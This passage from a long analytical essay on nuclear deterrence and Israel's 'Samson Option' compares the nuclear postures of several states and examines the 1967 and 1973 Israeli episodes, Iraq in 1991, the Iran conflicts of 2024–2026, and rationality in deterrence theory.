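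Britain today says it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies. It has not ruled out first use, but its letters of last resort cover only retaliation. Britain still depends on the United States for its missiles, which come from a shared pool. Kristensen and Korda note that it has not successfully test-launched one in more than a decade. The most recent attempt, in 2024, failed because of test equipment attached to the missile.

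### China and India

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A government can break such a promise quickly, but for decades China also kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which was consistent with the promise. Narang thinks China could settle for retaliation because an invader would have to fight across a huge and populous country, and because China's leaders wanted tight control of the weapons.

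China is now preparing to retaliate faster. The US defence department estimated in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and China is developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think China is doing this to strengthen its second strike. But if China plans to launch before incoming missiles land, a false alarm could lead it to strike first by mistake, despite its policy of retaliation.

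India announced a similar policy in 2003. It promised not to use nuclear weapons first and to answer a nuclear attack with massive retaliation, but it kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. George Fernandes, who was defence minister during the 2001–02 crisis with Pakistan, said India could survive a bomb or two, but "when we respond there will be no Pakistan" (quoted in Yusuf and Zeb, 2026, *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*). Rajnath Singh, a later defence minister, said in 2019 that India's future policy on first use would depend on circumstances.

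No neighbour could conquer either country quickly, so neither needs nuclear weapons to avoid being overrun. This is the main reason their threats differ from Israel's.

### Pakistan's four thresholds

Pakistan's army is smaller than India's, and several of its main cities are near the border. According to *Posturing for Peace?* (Narang, 2010), Pakistan changed from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998, the year of its nuclear tests. India's posture stayed the same.

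In January 2002, General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning, told visiting Italian scientists when his country would use nuclear weapons:

- if India attacked and took a large part of Pakistan's territory
- if India destroyed a large part of its land or air forces
- if India strangled it economically
- if India destabilised it politically or caused large-scale internal subversion

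The first two closely resemble the red lines that Israeli strategists reportedly discussed in the 1960s. The other two have no Israeli equivalent and are much vaguer. A blockade or an uprising can develop over months, and Pakistan could blame India for almost any unrest.

Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's military ruler, made the statement closest to the Samson Option that April, when he told a German magazine that nuclear weapons would be "a last resort", to be used only if Pakistan risked being "wiped off the map". In December, after the crisis had ended, he warned that if Indian troops moved a single step across the border, the war would not be conventional.

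Yusuf and Zeb dismiss the December remark as a performance for the domestic public. They read Kidwai's list as reassurance to Western governments that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons early in a war. Moeed Yusuf is a former Pakistani national security adviser, so his favourable reading is unsurprising, but the fairly extreme conditions on the list support it. Pakistan's later weapons are harder to reconcile with that reassurance. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, which it presents as a nuclear response to a limited Indian ground attack. Such a missile would be useful in the first days of an invasion, but nearly useless as a final act of punishment. Pakistan would still need to take several steps before using one, and Yusuf and Zeb find no public evidence that it has begun taking them in any crisis.

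### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs what followed. India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir on 7 May, and Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft, perhaps as many as four. Both sides then launched drone attacks. Early on 10 May, India hit at least 11 sites, including Nur Khan air base, whose military compound also contains the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners. The United States helped arrange a ceasefire that began later that day. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died.

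Indian social media carried rumours of a strike on a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. The Indian air force denied the strike, and the Stimson Center found very little evidence for it.

Observers disagree about whether Pakistan made a nuclear threat. Its prime minister called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal, and then cancelled it. BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) describes the announcement of the meeting as a "calculated reminder" of Pakistan's nuclear capability. Yusuf and Zeb say there was no notable nuclear signalling. The announcement does seem to have been meant to be noticed, but it was a mild threat, and the Stimson Center thinks there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises.

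American officials became alarmed on 9 May, before the heaviest strikes and the announcement, because of intelligence they have not made public. The Stimson Center suggests that Pakistan may have been preparing to launch conventional missiles, or that Washington may have detected changes in Pakistan's nuclear readiness. In some earlier crises, Pakistan seems to have made such changes mainly so that the Americans would notice. If it did so again, it was still using its old catalytic posture alongside the newer one.

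The conflict also shows a limit of Narang's finding. After he published it, India claimed a commando raid across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016, bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019 and attacked air bases deep in the country in 2025. The threat of early nuclear use did not prevent any of this. It may have helped prevent an invasion, since Indian and Pakistani ground forces did not fight anywhere along the border south of Kashmir. Both outcomes are roughly consistent with Kidwai's list.

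India did move towards two of his thresholds. Its attacks on air bases and radars weakened Pakistan's air force, and it suspended a treaty that governs most of Pakistan's river water. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war and respond "across the complete spectrum of National Power".

### "Half the world down"

Three months later, Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, told guests at a private dinner in Tampa, Florida, that if Pakistan thought it was going down, "we'll take half the world down with us", according to ThePrint's *Asim Munir’s India nuke threat from US ballroom*. This closely resembles the most alarming version of the Samson Option, in which the destruction reaches uninvolved countries.

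The organisers had banned phones and nobody circulated a text, so ThePrint, an Indian news site, pieced the remarks together from the memories of several guests. ThePrint's version is a threat by Pakistan, but one guest gave Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, a milder account in which Munir warned about the consequences of an Indian attack. According to this guest, Munir said that Indians who thought they could get rid of Pakistan with nuclear weapons did not understand that the effects would spread beyond South Asia and might reach half the world.

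India's foreign ministry accused Pakistan of "nuclear sabre-rattling". Pakistan's Foreign Office replied that India had twisted the remarks out of context, that Pakistan opposed the use or threat of force, and that its nuclear command was "under full civilian control".

Pakistan has no missile that could hit half the world, so the remark makes more sense as a claim about indirect effects. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from a war between India and Pakistan could cool the climate enough for more than two billion people to starve. The remark is still poor evidence of a policy, because it was made after dinner and witnesses remember it differently.

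### North Korea

In an article on possible North Korean and Iranian strategies, Narang argued that North Korea's choice depended on China's role as a patron. Chinese troops saved North Korea in 1950, and the two countries have had a defence treaty since 1961. But Kim Jong Un does not seem to be counting on China to rescue the country again. Kristensen and Korda report that he is developing both low-yield and high-yield warheads, with missiles for regional and intercontinental targets.

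Under an asymmetric escalation strategy, North Korea might fire low-yield weapons at South Korean ports and airfields to keep American reinforcements out, and hold back its long-range missiles to deter an American nuclear response. Its 2022 law allows it to use nuclear weapons to seize the initiative in a war, as well as in a crisis that threatens the state's existence.

The United States has said that Kim's government could not survive any use of nuclear weapons. If Kim believes this, using them early makes sense only if he expects to lose power anyway, which makes the threat closer to a last resort. But he might come to expect that very quickly, because American and South Korean forces could threaten his life in the first hours of a war.

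Gallois's argument fits North Korea well. The United States would gain little by conquering it, so even a modest chance of losing one American city might outweigh the benefit. South Korea might value reunification much more, but Seoul is so close to the border that North Korea could devastate it without a long-range missile.

### South Africa's plan to reveal its bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six bombs while Cuban troops with Soviet backing were fighting in nearby Angola. Its leaders feared an attack that they would have to face without allies, and from 1978 they had a plan with three stages:

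1. Say nothing about whether the country had nuclear weapons.
2. If it faced a serious threat, tell the United States and other Western governments privately that the bombs existed.
3. If they still did not help, announce the bombs publicly or test one.

South Africa's plan aimed its nuclear threat more at a potential rescuer, the United States, than at the enemy. Suppose that intervening would do 5 units of harm to US interests and that a nuclear explosion in southern Africa would do 50. Washington should then intervene if it thinks doing so would prevent an explosion that was otherwise more than 10% likely. South Africa therefore only had to persuade the Americans that it was likely enough to use a bomb, not that it certainly would.

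The Americans might instead have tightened sanctions or demanded the bombs. According to Narang, leaders in Pretoria believed the United States would "come running", while American leaders were less sure. Coe points out that Narang puts the probability of American help at perhaps only slightly above zero, which makes it odd to call the United States a reliable patron. Narang counts the case as only a partial success for his theory.

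Cuba agreed in 1988 to withdraw from Angola, and South Africa never had to find out whether the United States would come to its aid. President F. W. de Klerk had the bombs dismantled, then publicly disclosed in 1993 that they had existed.

### Who shares the Samson logic

As a last-resort threat against invasion, the Samson Option means that a state losing a conventional war would use nuclear weapons first, but only if its survival was at stake. The table compares both parts of this threat with what these states have said and built.

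| State | Possible first use against conventional attack | Reserved for the state's survival | Shares the logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Yes | In Musharraf's April 2002 statement, but the Nasr suggests earlier use | Largely |
| North Korea | Yes | Partly, since its law also covers seizing the initiative | Largely |
| France | Yes | No, vital interests are broader | Partly |
| Britain | Not ruled out | Mostly, but it also covers allies | Partly |
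| South Africa | Unclear | Yes, but the aim was rescue | Partly |
| China | No | Retaliation only | No |
| India | No | Retaliation only, with an exception for chemical and biological attack | No |

Pakistan and North Korea come closest to the Samson Option because each could lose a conventional war to a stronger enemy nearby. Both have prepared to use nuclear weapons before they collapse, while a strike might still stop an invasion. South Africa resembled Israel during Israel's catalytic period, when nuclear weapons might have been most useful for getting help from Washington.

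The term "Samson Option" would apply to China and India only if it meant any devastating second strike, but by that definition almost every nuclear state has one.

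## Whether Israel's arsenal has deterred attacks

Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities in 1991, Hamas raided southern Israel in 2023, and Iran has fired missiles at Israel every year since 2024. Israel had nuclear weapons throughout, so these attacks were failures of deterrence. Successes are much harder to identify because there is no record of why an attack did not happen. If a Syrian general gave up a plan to march on Haifa, for example, he may have feared Israel's nuclear weapons, its air force or his own president.

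### What fifty quiet years can prove

No army has tried to overrun Israel in the 53 years since the 1973 war. How much this says about nuclear weapons depends on how likely such an attempt was without them. Suppose that some neighbour would otherwise have tried with a 1% chance each year. Even if the weapons deterred nobody, the chance of 53 quiet years would be

0.99⁵³ ≈ 59%

so the quiet is no surprise and proves little. If the yearly chance was 5%, it would be

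0.95⁵³ ≈ 7%

and the quiet would need explaining. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that the weapons prevent every such attempt and that they prevent none should end up 63% confident in the weapons in the first case and 94% confident in the second. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The yearly chance must also have fallen for reasons that had nothing to do with Dimona. Egypt made peace in 1979, and the Soviet Union, which had armed Syria and Iraq, collapsed in 1991.

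Israel's arsenal plainly does not deter all attacks, and whether it deters attempts to destroy the state has never been clearly tested. History suggests that it may deter chemical and biological attacks. Egypt used poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq used it against Iran and the Kurds in the 1980s, and Syria used it in its civil war, but none of them used it against Israel. All three apparently feared Israel's response more than that of weaker enemies, though Israel could also have hurt them badly without nuclear weapons.

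### The Sinai plan of 1967

Israel first considered using its new weapons to frighten an enemy in the weeks before the Six-Day War, when Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Yitzhak Yaakov, a retired brigadier general who had overseen weapons development for the army, described the plan to Avner Cohen in interviews in 1999 and 2000. The Wilson Center published the interviews in 2017, after Yaakov's death.

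Helicopters would have carried paratroopers and a nuclear device to a mountaintop in eastern Sinai, about 20 kilometres from a large Egyptian base at Abu Ageila. The team would have set off the device as a warning if Israel had been losing the war. Yaakov said he flew out to look at the site but turned back when Egyptian jets took off. Israel won in six days and did not need the plan.

The general idea of a demonstration blast has decent support. Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, writes that on 1 June 1967 Shimon Peres proposed a nuclear test in southern Israel to deter the Arabs and prevent the war, and that several sources confirm this. Yaakov described a different plan, for an explosion on Egyptian soil during a war that was going badly. The details about the mountaintop and the helicopters rest mainly on what he said more than thirty years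 later. Israel prosecuted him in 2001 for disclosing secrets, and a court gave him a suspended sentence. The prosecution suggests that officials thought he knew real secrets, but it does not confirm any particular detail.

The episode offers some evidence of how Israeli officials thought, but very little about whether the weapons deterred anyone, because Egypt didn't know about either proposal and Israel fired first. The reactor may have added to the danger. Egyptian reconnaissance aircraft flew over Dimona twice in May 1967, and Israeli leaders feared that Egypt was about to bomb the reactor.

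### Dayan's proposal of 7 October 1973

On the afternoon of 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on land Israel had captured six years earlier. Within a day, about 90,000 Egyptian soldiers had crossed the Suez Canal with some 850 tanks. Syrian troops held more than half of the Golan Heights and were a few kilometres from Israeli towns in Galilee, according to *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, a study for the American research organisation CNA (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013). After visiting both fronts, Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, spoke of the fall of the "Third Temple", meaning the state of Israel.

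Dayan met Prime Minister Golda Meir and other ministers on 7 October. Cohen has read the official minutes, which begin at 2:50 p.m. Dayan said the Arabs were fighting for the whole land of Israel, and Meir saw no reason why they would stop. The formal meeting ended at 4:20, most of the staff left, and nobody took notes of what came next.

The account of what happened next comes from Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to the minister Yisrael Galili, who had been waiting in the corridor. In *Interview with Arnan 'Sini' Azaryahu by Avner Cohen* (Cohen, 2008), he says that Dayan had his hand on the door handle when he mentioned, as if he had almost forgotten, that Israel should prepare a nuclear "demonstration". Dayan had already brought Shalheveth Freier, the head of the atomic energy commission, who was sitting outside. Dayan argued that if Meir ordered the preparations now, a later decision would take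 minutes to carry out instead of half a day.

Galili and Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, were furious. They said reserve units were on their way to the Golan and would soon change the balance there. Meir told Dayan to forget it. Dayan accepted this but was not convinced, and Galili went back into the office to make sure somebody told Freier as well.

Azaryahu wasn't in the room. Galili told him the story over a meal that day, and Azaryahu was 91 when he recorded it. Cohen worked out the date of the meeting himself, and Azaryahu had placed it a day or two later in earlier conversations. Azaryahu's account also differs from the minutes on a few side issues, such as when the chief of staff was present. But people tend to remember the main events of a dramatic episode better than the minor details, and some independent evidence supports his account.

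Raz quotes notes that Haim Bar-Lev, who commanded the southern front for much of the war, typed up afterwards and kept in his safe. According to the notes, Meir told him that Dayan wanted to retreat on both fronts and, if that did not help, to use unconventional means, "as in 'let me die with the Philistines'". It is unclear whether Dayan, Meir or Bar-Lev chose Samson's words, but no other known document comes as close to linking the Samson image with a real wartime decision. The notes also suggest something more drastic than a demonstration.

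Nobody knows what Dayan's demonstration would have looked like. Cohen thinks the most likely plan was to explode one or more bombs at night, high over empty parts of Egypt or Syria, so that people in Cairo and Damascus would see the flash. He doubts that it was an underground test, which would have taken too long to set up and might not have frightened anyone. He estimates that Israel had 10 to 20 bombs, probably stored in pieces, and thinks French-built Mirage jets would have carried them because Israel had promised not to use American aircraft for nuclear missions.

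Cohen sees the proposal as an act of despair by a man close to a breakdown. Raz points out that Dayan had for years wanted Israel to rely openly on nuclear deterrence, and still did in 1976, long after the panic had ended. Both can be right, since a frightened minister is likely to propose a policy he already favours.

### Was there a nuclear alert?

Seymour Hersh went much further, writing that on 8 October the war cabinet decided to arm its nuclear missiles and eight F-4 jets, with Egyptian and Syrian military headquarters among the first targets. He wrote that Israel then told Washington what it had done, aiming to force the United States to send weapons by air, which he called nuclear blackmail.

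Very little supports this story. Cohen found no mention of nuclear weapons in the minutes of 8 October, a day that Israeli leaders began with high hopes for a counterattack. Simcha Dinitz, the ambassador who supposedly delivered the threat, denied making one, and Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, also denied that he had. Hersh also says that an American KH-11 satellite photographed the missile launchers, but the United States did not launch its first KH-11 until 1976.

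Colby and colleagues at CNA spent almost a year searching open and classified American archives and interviewing American and Israeli officials. They found no document describing an Israeli alert and no basis for the blackmail story. Kissinger used the word "blackmail" in his memoirs, but they think he meant Dinitz's proposal that Meir fly to Washington during the war to plead for weapons. The airlift began in earnest on 13 October, after the Soviet Union started supplying the Arabs and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, rejected a ceasefire.

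William Quandt, who handled the Middle East on the White House's National Security Council staff, said he remembered seeing an intelligence report between 7 and 9 October that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho missiles. He assumed the missiles had nuclear warheads because they were too inaccurate to be much use with ordinary ones. He did not think Israel was sending a message, and he never heard anyone discuss the report.

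Colby and colleagues found Quandt credible. They concluded that Israel probably took some steps to ready its nuclear forces, that these were precautions rather than signals, and that American intelligence noticed them but no American decision changed as a result. They also thought it quite possible that Dayan ordered the steps without Meir's approval.

Raz thinks Quandt confused two events. On 17 October an American satellite found Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt's Nile Delta. Israel's chief of staff responded by deploying a Jericho battery without camouflage, so that Soviet satellites would see it and Moscow would tell Cairo. Yuval Ne'eman, Dayan's liaison with the Americans, said this was the first time Israel had deployed its Jericho missiles. If Quandt was remembering that deployment, there was no early alert.

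Raz's theory would explain why Kissinger, his deputy Brent Scowcroft and the defence secretary James Schlesinger remembered nothing about an early alert. He also shows that Quandt's story was less consistent than the CNA team believed. Ne'eman recalled Quandt telling a 1996 conference that Washington had taken the readiness report as a tacit message. But the CNA team knew about the October 17 deployment and treated it as a separate incident. Peres firmly denied that there had been an alert but allowed that there might have been an "operational check". A check on the missiles in the first days of the war could well have produced the report Quandt remembered.

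A minor precaution therefore seems slightly more likely than none, but the case that Dayan acted without Meir's knowledge is weak. He had given an order about the nuclear project in 1967 before consulting the prime minister, as Raz acknowledges, but by Azaryahu's account he asked for permission in 1973 and accepted the refusal.

The disagreement has limited bearing on deterrence, because neither side thinks that Israel's missiles changed American policy. Israel's mere possession of the bomb may have had a little influence, which would be a weak form of existential deterrence acting on a friendly state. Quandt thought a desperate Israel had "a kind of blackmail potential" without anyone having to say so, while William Colby, then director of the CIA, said the weapons were at most in the back of officials' minds.

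### Why Egypt and Syria stopped where they did

Egypt and Syria had far more modest aims than Dayan feared. Sadat wanted to recover Egypt's prestige and force the United States and Israel to negotiate. According to Raz, the Egyptian plan was to take a strip up to ten kilometres deep east of the canal, some 200 kilometres from Israel proper. Syria wanted the Golan Heights back. Its high command ordered troops not to cross the Jordan River without permission, and on the first day of the war President Hafez al-Assad asked the Soviet Union to call for a ceasefire two days later.

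We would expect these limits if the Samson Option was working, since both armies fought over occupied land and did not invade Israel itself. Colby and colleagues report that in 1977 Sadat told Ezer Weizman, Israel's defence minister, that he had never meant to go deeper into Sinai because "he knew what Israel had". The Israeli historian Shlomo Aronson suggests that Arab planners may have feared a nuclear threat guarding the pre-1967 borders.

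But Sadat made that remark to an Israeli minister in the year he began to make peace, and it reached the CNA team second-hand. Egypt's security archives are closed. Yair Evron, an Israeli strategist, thinks nuclear weapons played no part in Sadat's planning, because he never expected his army to get further than the Sinai passes, 30 to 40 kilometres from the canal.

Egypt's conventional weakness is enough to explain its plan. Its army could beat Israeli aircraft only while it stayed within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles near the canal. When it advanced towards the passes on 14 October, partly to relieve pressure on Syria, it lost more than 200 tanks in a day. Sadat also had to consider the United States. According to Aronson, President Nixon warned Arab ambassadors a few days into the war that their armies must not cross the pre-1967 lines. Sadat would probably have fought much the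 same war against an Israel without nuclear weapons.

The Syrian case is a little harder to settle. On 7 October 1973, Syrian tanks stopped on the Golan while it was still light and few Israeli troops stood in their way. Martin van Creveld speculated that Israel had hinted to Damascus that it might use nuclear weapons. Colby and colleagues list more ordinary explanations, including heavy losses, fuel shortages and a rigid plan that required the leading units to wait for those behind. They also doubt that Syria could have detected any change in Israel's nuclear forces.

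The 1973 war therefore shows that Israel's arsenal did not prevent a large conventional attack on land that Israel occupied. It mildly supports the idea that the arsenal helped keep that attack away from Israel itself. More worryingly, it shows that a government can think a red line has been crossed when the attacker has stayed well clear of it. Sadat tried to tell the world before the war that his aims were limited, but Israel's leaders did not know that the attackers meant to stop, and on the second day Meir and Dayan believed they were fighting for the country's existence.

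### Iraq's missiles in 1991

In January and February 1991, while an American-led coalition was driving Iraq out of Kuwait, Iraq fired about 40 modified Scud missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads. The missiles killed two people directly, and several more died of heart attacks or from misusing their gas masks. Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had also filled 75 warheads for these missiles with chemical or biological agents. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had often used gas before, so his decision not to use these warheads against Israel needs an explanation.

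After the 2003 invasion, American forces captured thousands of hours of recordings from Saddam's meetings. In one from January 1991, which American weapons investigators published in 2004, he ordered chemical and biological weapons made ready in case he decided to use them. He named Saudi cities as targets, then all Israeli cities, starting with Tel Aviv, so he had evidently not ruled out using these weapons against Israel. The table lists the main explanations for why he never gave the final order.

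| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of Israeli nuclear retaliation | Saddam took Israel's bomb seriously, and the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, publicly raised the possibility | Iraq still fired at Israeli cities, and said it had aimed at Dimona |
| Fear of the American response | Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, said in 1995 that Iraq had read a letter from President George H. W. Bush as a nuclear threat | The same letter warned against destroying Kuwait's oil wells, and Iraq set them on fire |
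| Saving the weapons for the regime's last stand | Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that Iraq's sovereignty had not been at stake | He was a prisoner with reasons to look restrained |
| Doubts about the warheads | They were crude, and the impact would have destroyed much of the agent | Even a poor chemical attack would have caused terror |
| No need for them | Conventional missiles might have been enough to draw Israel in and split the Arab members of the coalition | A chemical attack would have made an Israeli response more likely |

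The first three explanations fit together fairly well. Saddam could expect severe retaliation from two countries if he used gas, and he could expect to stay in power if he did not, because the coalition never marched on Baghdad. He seems to have had his own last-resort threat, but the situation he reserved it for never arose. Israel's arsenal probably contributed to his restraint, as did the much larger American force already bombing him, but the records do not show which he feared more.

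The captured Iraqi records are more informative about conventional war. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki used them to study why Saddam had wanted nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s he told Iraqi officials that if Arab armies attacked to recover their lost land, Israel would threaten to use the atomic bomb. Without a bomb of their own, he said, the Arabs would have to stop. With one, they could fight a long conventional war while each side's nuclear weapons deterred the other from using its own. Brands and Palkki conclude that he wanted the bomb largely to make such a war possible, not to destroy Israel in a surprise nuclear attack.

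Saddam's remarks are some of the best evidence that Israel's unstated threat has influenced an enemy, because he was speaking to his own side and had no reason to flatter Israel. They also fit the stability-instability paradox. But they prove only so much, because Saddam talked about many wars he never fought, and Iraq, which has no border with Israel, would have needed its neighbours' help to attack it.

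Saddam also put Israel's nuclear threshold lower than Sadat apparently did. He thought Israel would threaten to use nuclear weapons to keep the land it had taken in 1967, but Sadat, who had no nuclear weapons, had attacked that land without facing such a threat. Saddam's belief may have given Israel some extra deterrence that Sadat's did not.

### Hamas and Iran, 2023 to 2026

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. It was the deadliest day in Israel's history, and Israel's nuclear weapons did not prevent it. Gaza is too close to Israeli towns for a nuclear strike to make sense, and Hamas could not have conquered Israel.

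Iran's attacks are a better test because Iran is a state with cities and an army to lose. Until 2024 it had mostly fought Israel through allied groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, but that year it began firing at Israel from its own territory.

| Iranian attack | What came before it | What Iran fired at Israel |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | An Israeli strike on Iran's consulate compound in Damascus | More than 300 drones and missiles |
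| October 2024 | The killing of the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah | About 200 ballistic missiles |
| June 2025 | An Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear sites and commanders | More than 500 ballistic missiles in 12 days |
| February to April 2026 | An American and Israeli attack on Iran | Repeated missile attacks until a ceasefire |
| June 2026 | An Israeli strike on the southern suburbs of Beirut | The first missiles since the ceasefire |

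All five attacks followed Israeli attacks. Retaliation is harder to deter than an unprompted attack, because a government that has just lost its generals expects to lose more by doing nothing. In the earlier example, adding a loss from waiting raised the probability of a nuclear response needed to deter an attack to 27%. Iran's leaders can hardly have thought a nuclear response to conventional missiles was that likely.

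The present war began on 28 February 2026. The opening American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). A ceasefire halted the main fighting on 8 April. *No victory, no defeat* (Hussain, 2026) reported that by mid-June the war had killed thousands of people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

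Iranian missiles targeted Dimona during the war without bringing a nuclear response, and Iran has continued to threaten the site. In November its state broadcaster warned that new attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities could expose Israel's to "crushing Iranian missile strikes" (Press TV, *How renewed US-Israeli aggression against Iran could put Israeli nuclear infrastructure*, 2026). Iran was trying to deter attacks by threatening a nuclear programme that was itself meant to deter attacks on Israel.

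In a small reversal of the usual roles, Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, also openly tried to deter nuclear-armed Israel during the June exchange. Space War's *Iran launches missiles at Israel for first time since Mideast truce*, an AFP report, says that Iran's Revolutionary Guards called their missiles a "warning" and threatened wider strikes if Israel repeated its aggression. Donald Trump said he would tell Benjamin Netanyahu not to retaliate, but the next day WPLG's *The Latest* (2026) reported that the two countries had fired at each other and that the Houthis had launched a missile at Israel from Yemen.

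The United States and Iran signed a 60-day ceasefire on 17 June, but it held for little more than a week, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). The two countries bombarded each other for weeks in July, largely over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. At the end of August, Ben Ari wrote in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) that the future of Iran's nuclear programme was unresolved.

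In early December the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in the spring. ABC News reported that the US navy was blockading Iran's ports, Iran was claiming control of the Strait of Hormuz, and peace talks had stalled. Trump said on 1 December that he no longer thought an agreement was necessary. Iranian officials said the same day that they had "clear, specific" plans to end the blockade by force, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). The latest incidents have mostly involved tankers and American forces near the strait, not attacks on Israel.

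### Attacks below the last-resort threshold

Analysts of the current war seldom treat Israel's nuclear weapons as a reason for Iran not to attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the ceasefire really survived the latest US-Iran tensions?* concludes that Iran has shown it can still inflict damage, and that Israel is trying to preserve deterrence without losing Washington's diplomatic framework. The deterrence it describes comes from aircraft and conventional bombs. This agrees with Vipin Narang's finding that an assured retaliation posture does not reliably deter conventional attacks.

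This weakness has two main explanations. Louis René Beres argues in JURIST that weapons that appear "too apocalyptic" might not deter, because the more destructive they look, the less willing Israel may seem to use them. Raz blames Israel's silence about its arsenal, arguing that nuclear opacity took the weapons out of the regional conflict and gave up most of their influence.

Beres's explanation fits the recent attacks better. Iran's leaders already knew about the arsenal, so Israel's silence about it was not the main problem. They could also see that missile attacks like those of June 2025, which killed about 30 people in Israel, would not destroy a country of ten million.

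Iran may still have kept its attacks smaller than it otherwise would have. In April 2024 it gave so much warning that Israel and its partners shot down nearly everything. But Iran had good reason to fear Israeli and American aircraft, and it was much less careful once those aircraft were bombing Tehran. If it had mainly feared nuclear weapons, it would probably have been most careful in 2026, when Israel was fighting hardest and Iran was aiming missiles at Dimona.

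Israel's enemies also learn from every attack that it absorbs without using nuclear weapons. After 1991 they knew that 40 missiles on Israeli cities were not enough to bring a nuclear response, and after 2025 they knew that 500 were not. This has probably made them somewhat less cautious than a leader like Saddam once was. They still do not know how Israel would respond if an army reached the coastal plain or a chemical warhead hit Tel Aviv, because Iran has tried neither.

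## What it means to call an opponent irrational

People who doubt that a nuclear threat would stop a particular enemy often call that enemy irrational. The word covers several conditions that affect deterrence in very different ways. A leader with monstrous aims, one who has misread the other side and one who has lost control of the army might all attack despite the threat, but no single remedy would work for all three.

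### What the theory requires

Deterrence theory defines rationality narrowly. A rational leader ranks the possible outcomes consistently and chooses the action that does best by that ranking, given his beliefs about the likely results. Consistency mainly means that the ranking is not circular. A leader who would rather fight than give up a province, and would rather give up the province than make a humiliating apology, should also prefer fighting to apologising. If he would rather apologise than fight, he lacks the settled ranking that a threat depends on.

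Under this definition, an opponent can be rational while holding evil or extreme aims, or even false beliefs. Jablonsky (1991), in *Strategic Rationality Is Not Enough*, a study of Hitler for the US Army War College, describes a dispute between two philosophers. Abraham Kaplan thought that reason should judge ends as well as means, which would make Satan "a fool from beginning to end". Felix Oppenheim replied that if Satan has a fine mind, he is a rational actor, and that this is why he is so dangerous. Oppenheim's usage is more helpful here, because a clear-headed enemy with evil aims can still respond to threats.

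Louis René Beres uses "irrational" more loosely. In The Jewish Press in 2004, he wrote that an irrational state may still rank its preferences consistently, so threats other than massive retaliation might deter it. In deterrence theory, such a state would count as rational but with unusual preferences.

Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, argue that rational deterrence theory requires only that leaders' behaviour fit the rules of rational choice, so leaders need not calculate expected values consciously. The two disagree with each other about whether leaders often do so.

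Defenders of deterrence also make inconsistent assumptions about rationality. Frank Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* shows this with the game of Chicken, in which each side scores 4 if it challenges and the other backs down, 3 if both keep the peace, 2 if it backs down and 1 if they fight. When one side keeps the peace, the other does better by challenging it, so peace should not last. To explain why peace lasts, these defenders have to treat each side as rational when it faces a threat and irrational when it makes one. A government that worries about an irrational enemy may therefore be relying on that enemy to think the government irrational enough to retaliate.

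### Five conditions and the formula

In the standard example, with a gain G of 10 and a net loss C of 100, an attacker holds back when it believes the chance of retaliation, p, is above G/(G + C), or about 9%. The table shows how five conditions that people call irrational would change the calculation.

| Condition | Effect on the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual aims | G is larger | A prize of 1,000 raises the threshold to 91% |
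| High tolerance of loss | C is smaller | A felt loss of only 10 raises the threshold to 50% |
| False beliefs | The attacker's p is wrong | It attacks because it sees a 5% chance of retaliation when the real chance is 60% |
| Disordered judgement | The attacker does not compare p with the threshold | If it ignores the threat one time in five, no threat prevents those attacks |
| Nobody in control | There is no single G, C or p | If four armed factions each have a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 81% |

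Unusual aims are hard to offset by threatening more harm. To bring the threshold back to 9% against a prize of 1,000, the defender would have to threaten a loss of 10,000, which may be more than any arsenal could inflict. Denial may work better, because if good defences cut the expected prize to 100, the threshold falls to 50% with no change in the threatened harm.

An opponent with a high tolerance for loss may not care about what the defender threatens to destroy. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), points out that nobody could have coerced Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, by threatening to destroy his cities. Some opponents even want the punishment. President Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the fighting there damaged American property. Both Cuban factions thought American intervention would help them, so they began attacking American property.

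An attacker that welcomes its own destruction is a more extreme case. Suppose retaliation were worth +5 to it instead of −100. It would then gain from attacking whether or not anyone retaliated, so no value of p could deter it. If it valued destruction more than victory, a more believable threat would encourage it to attack.

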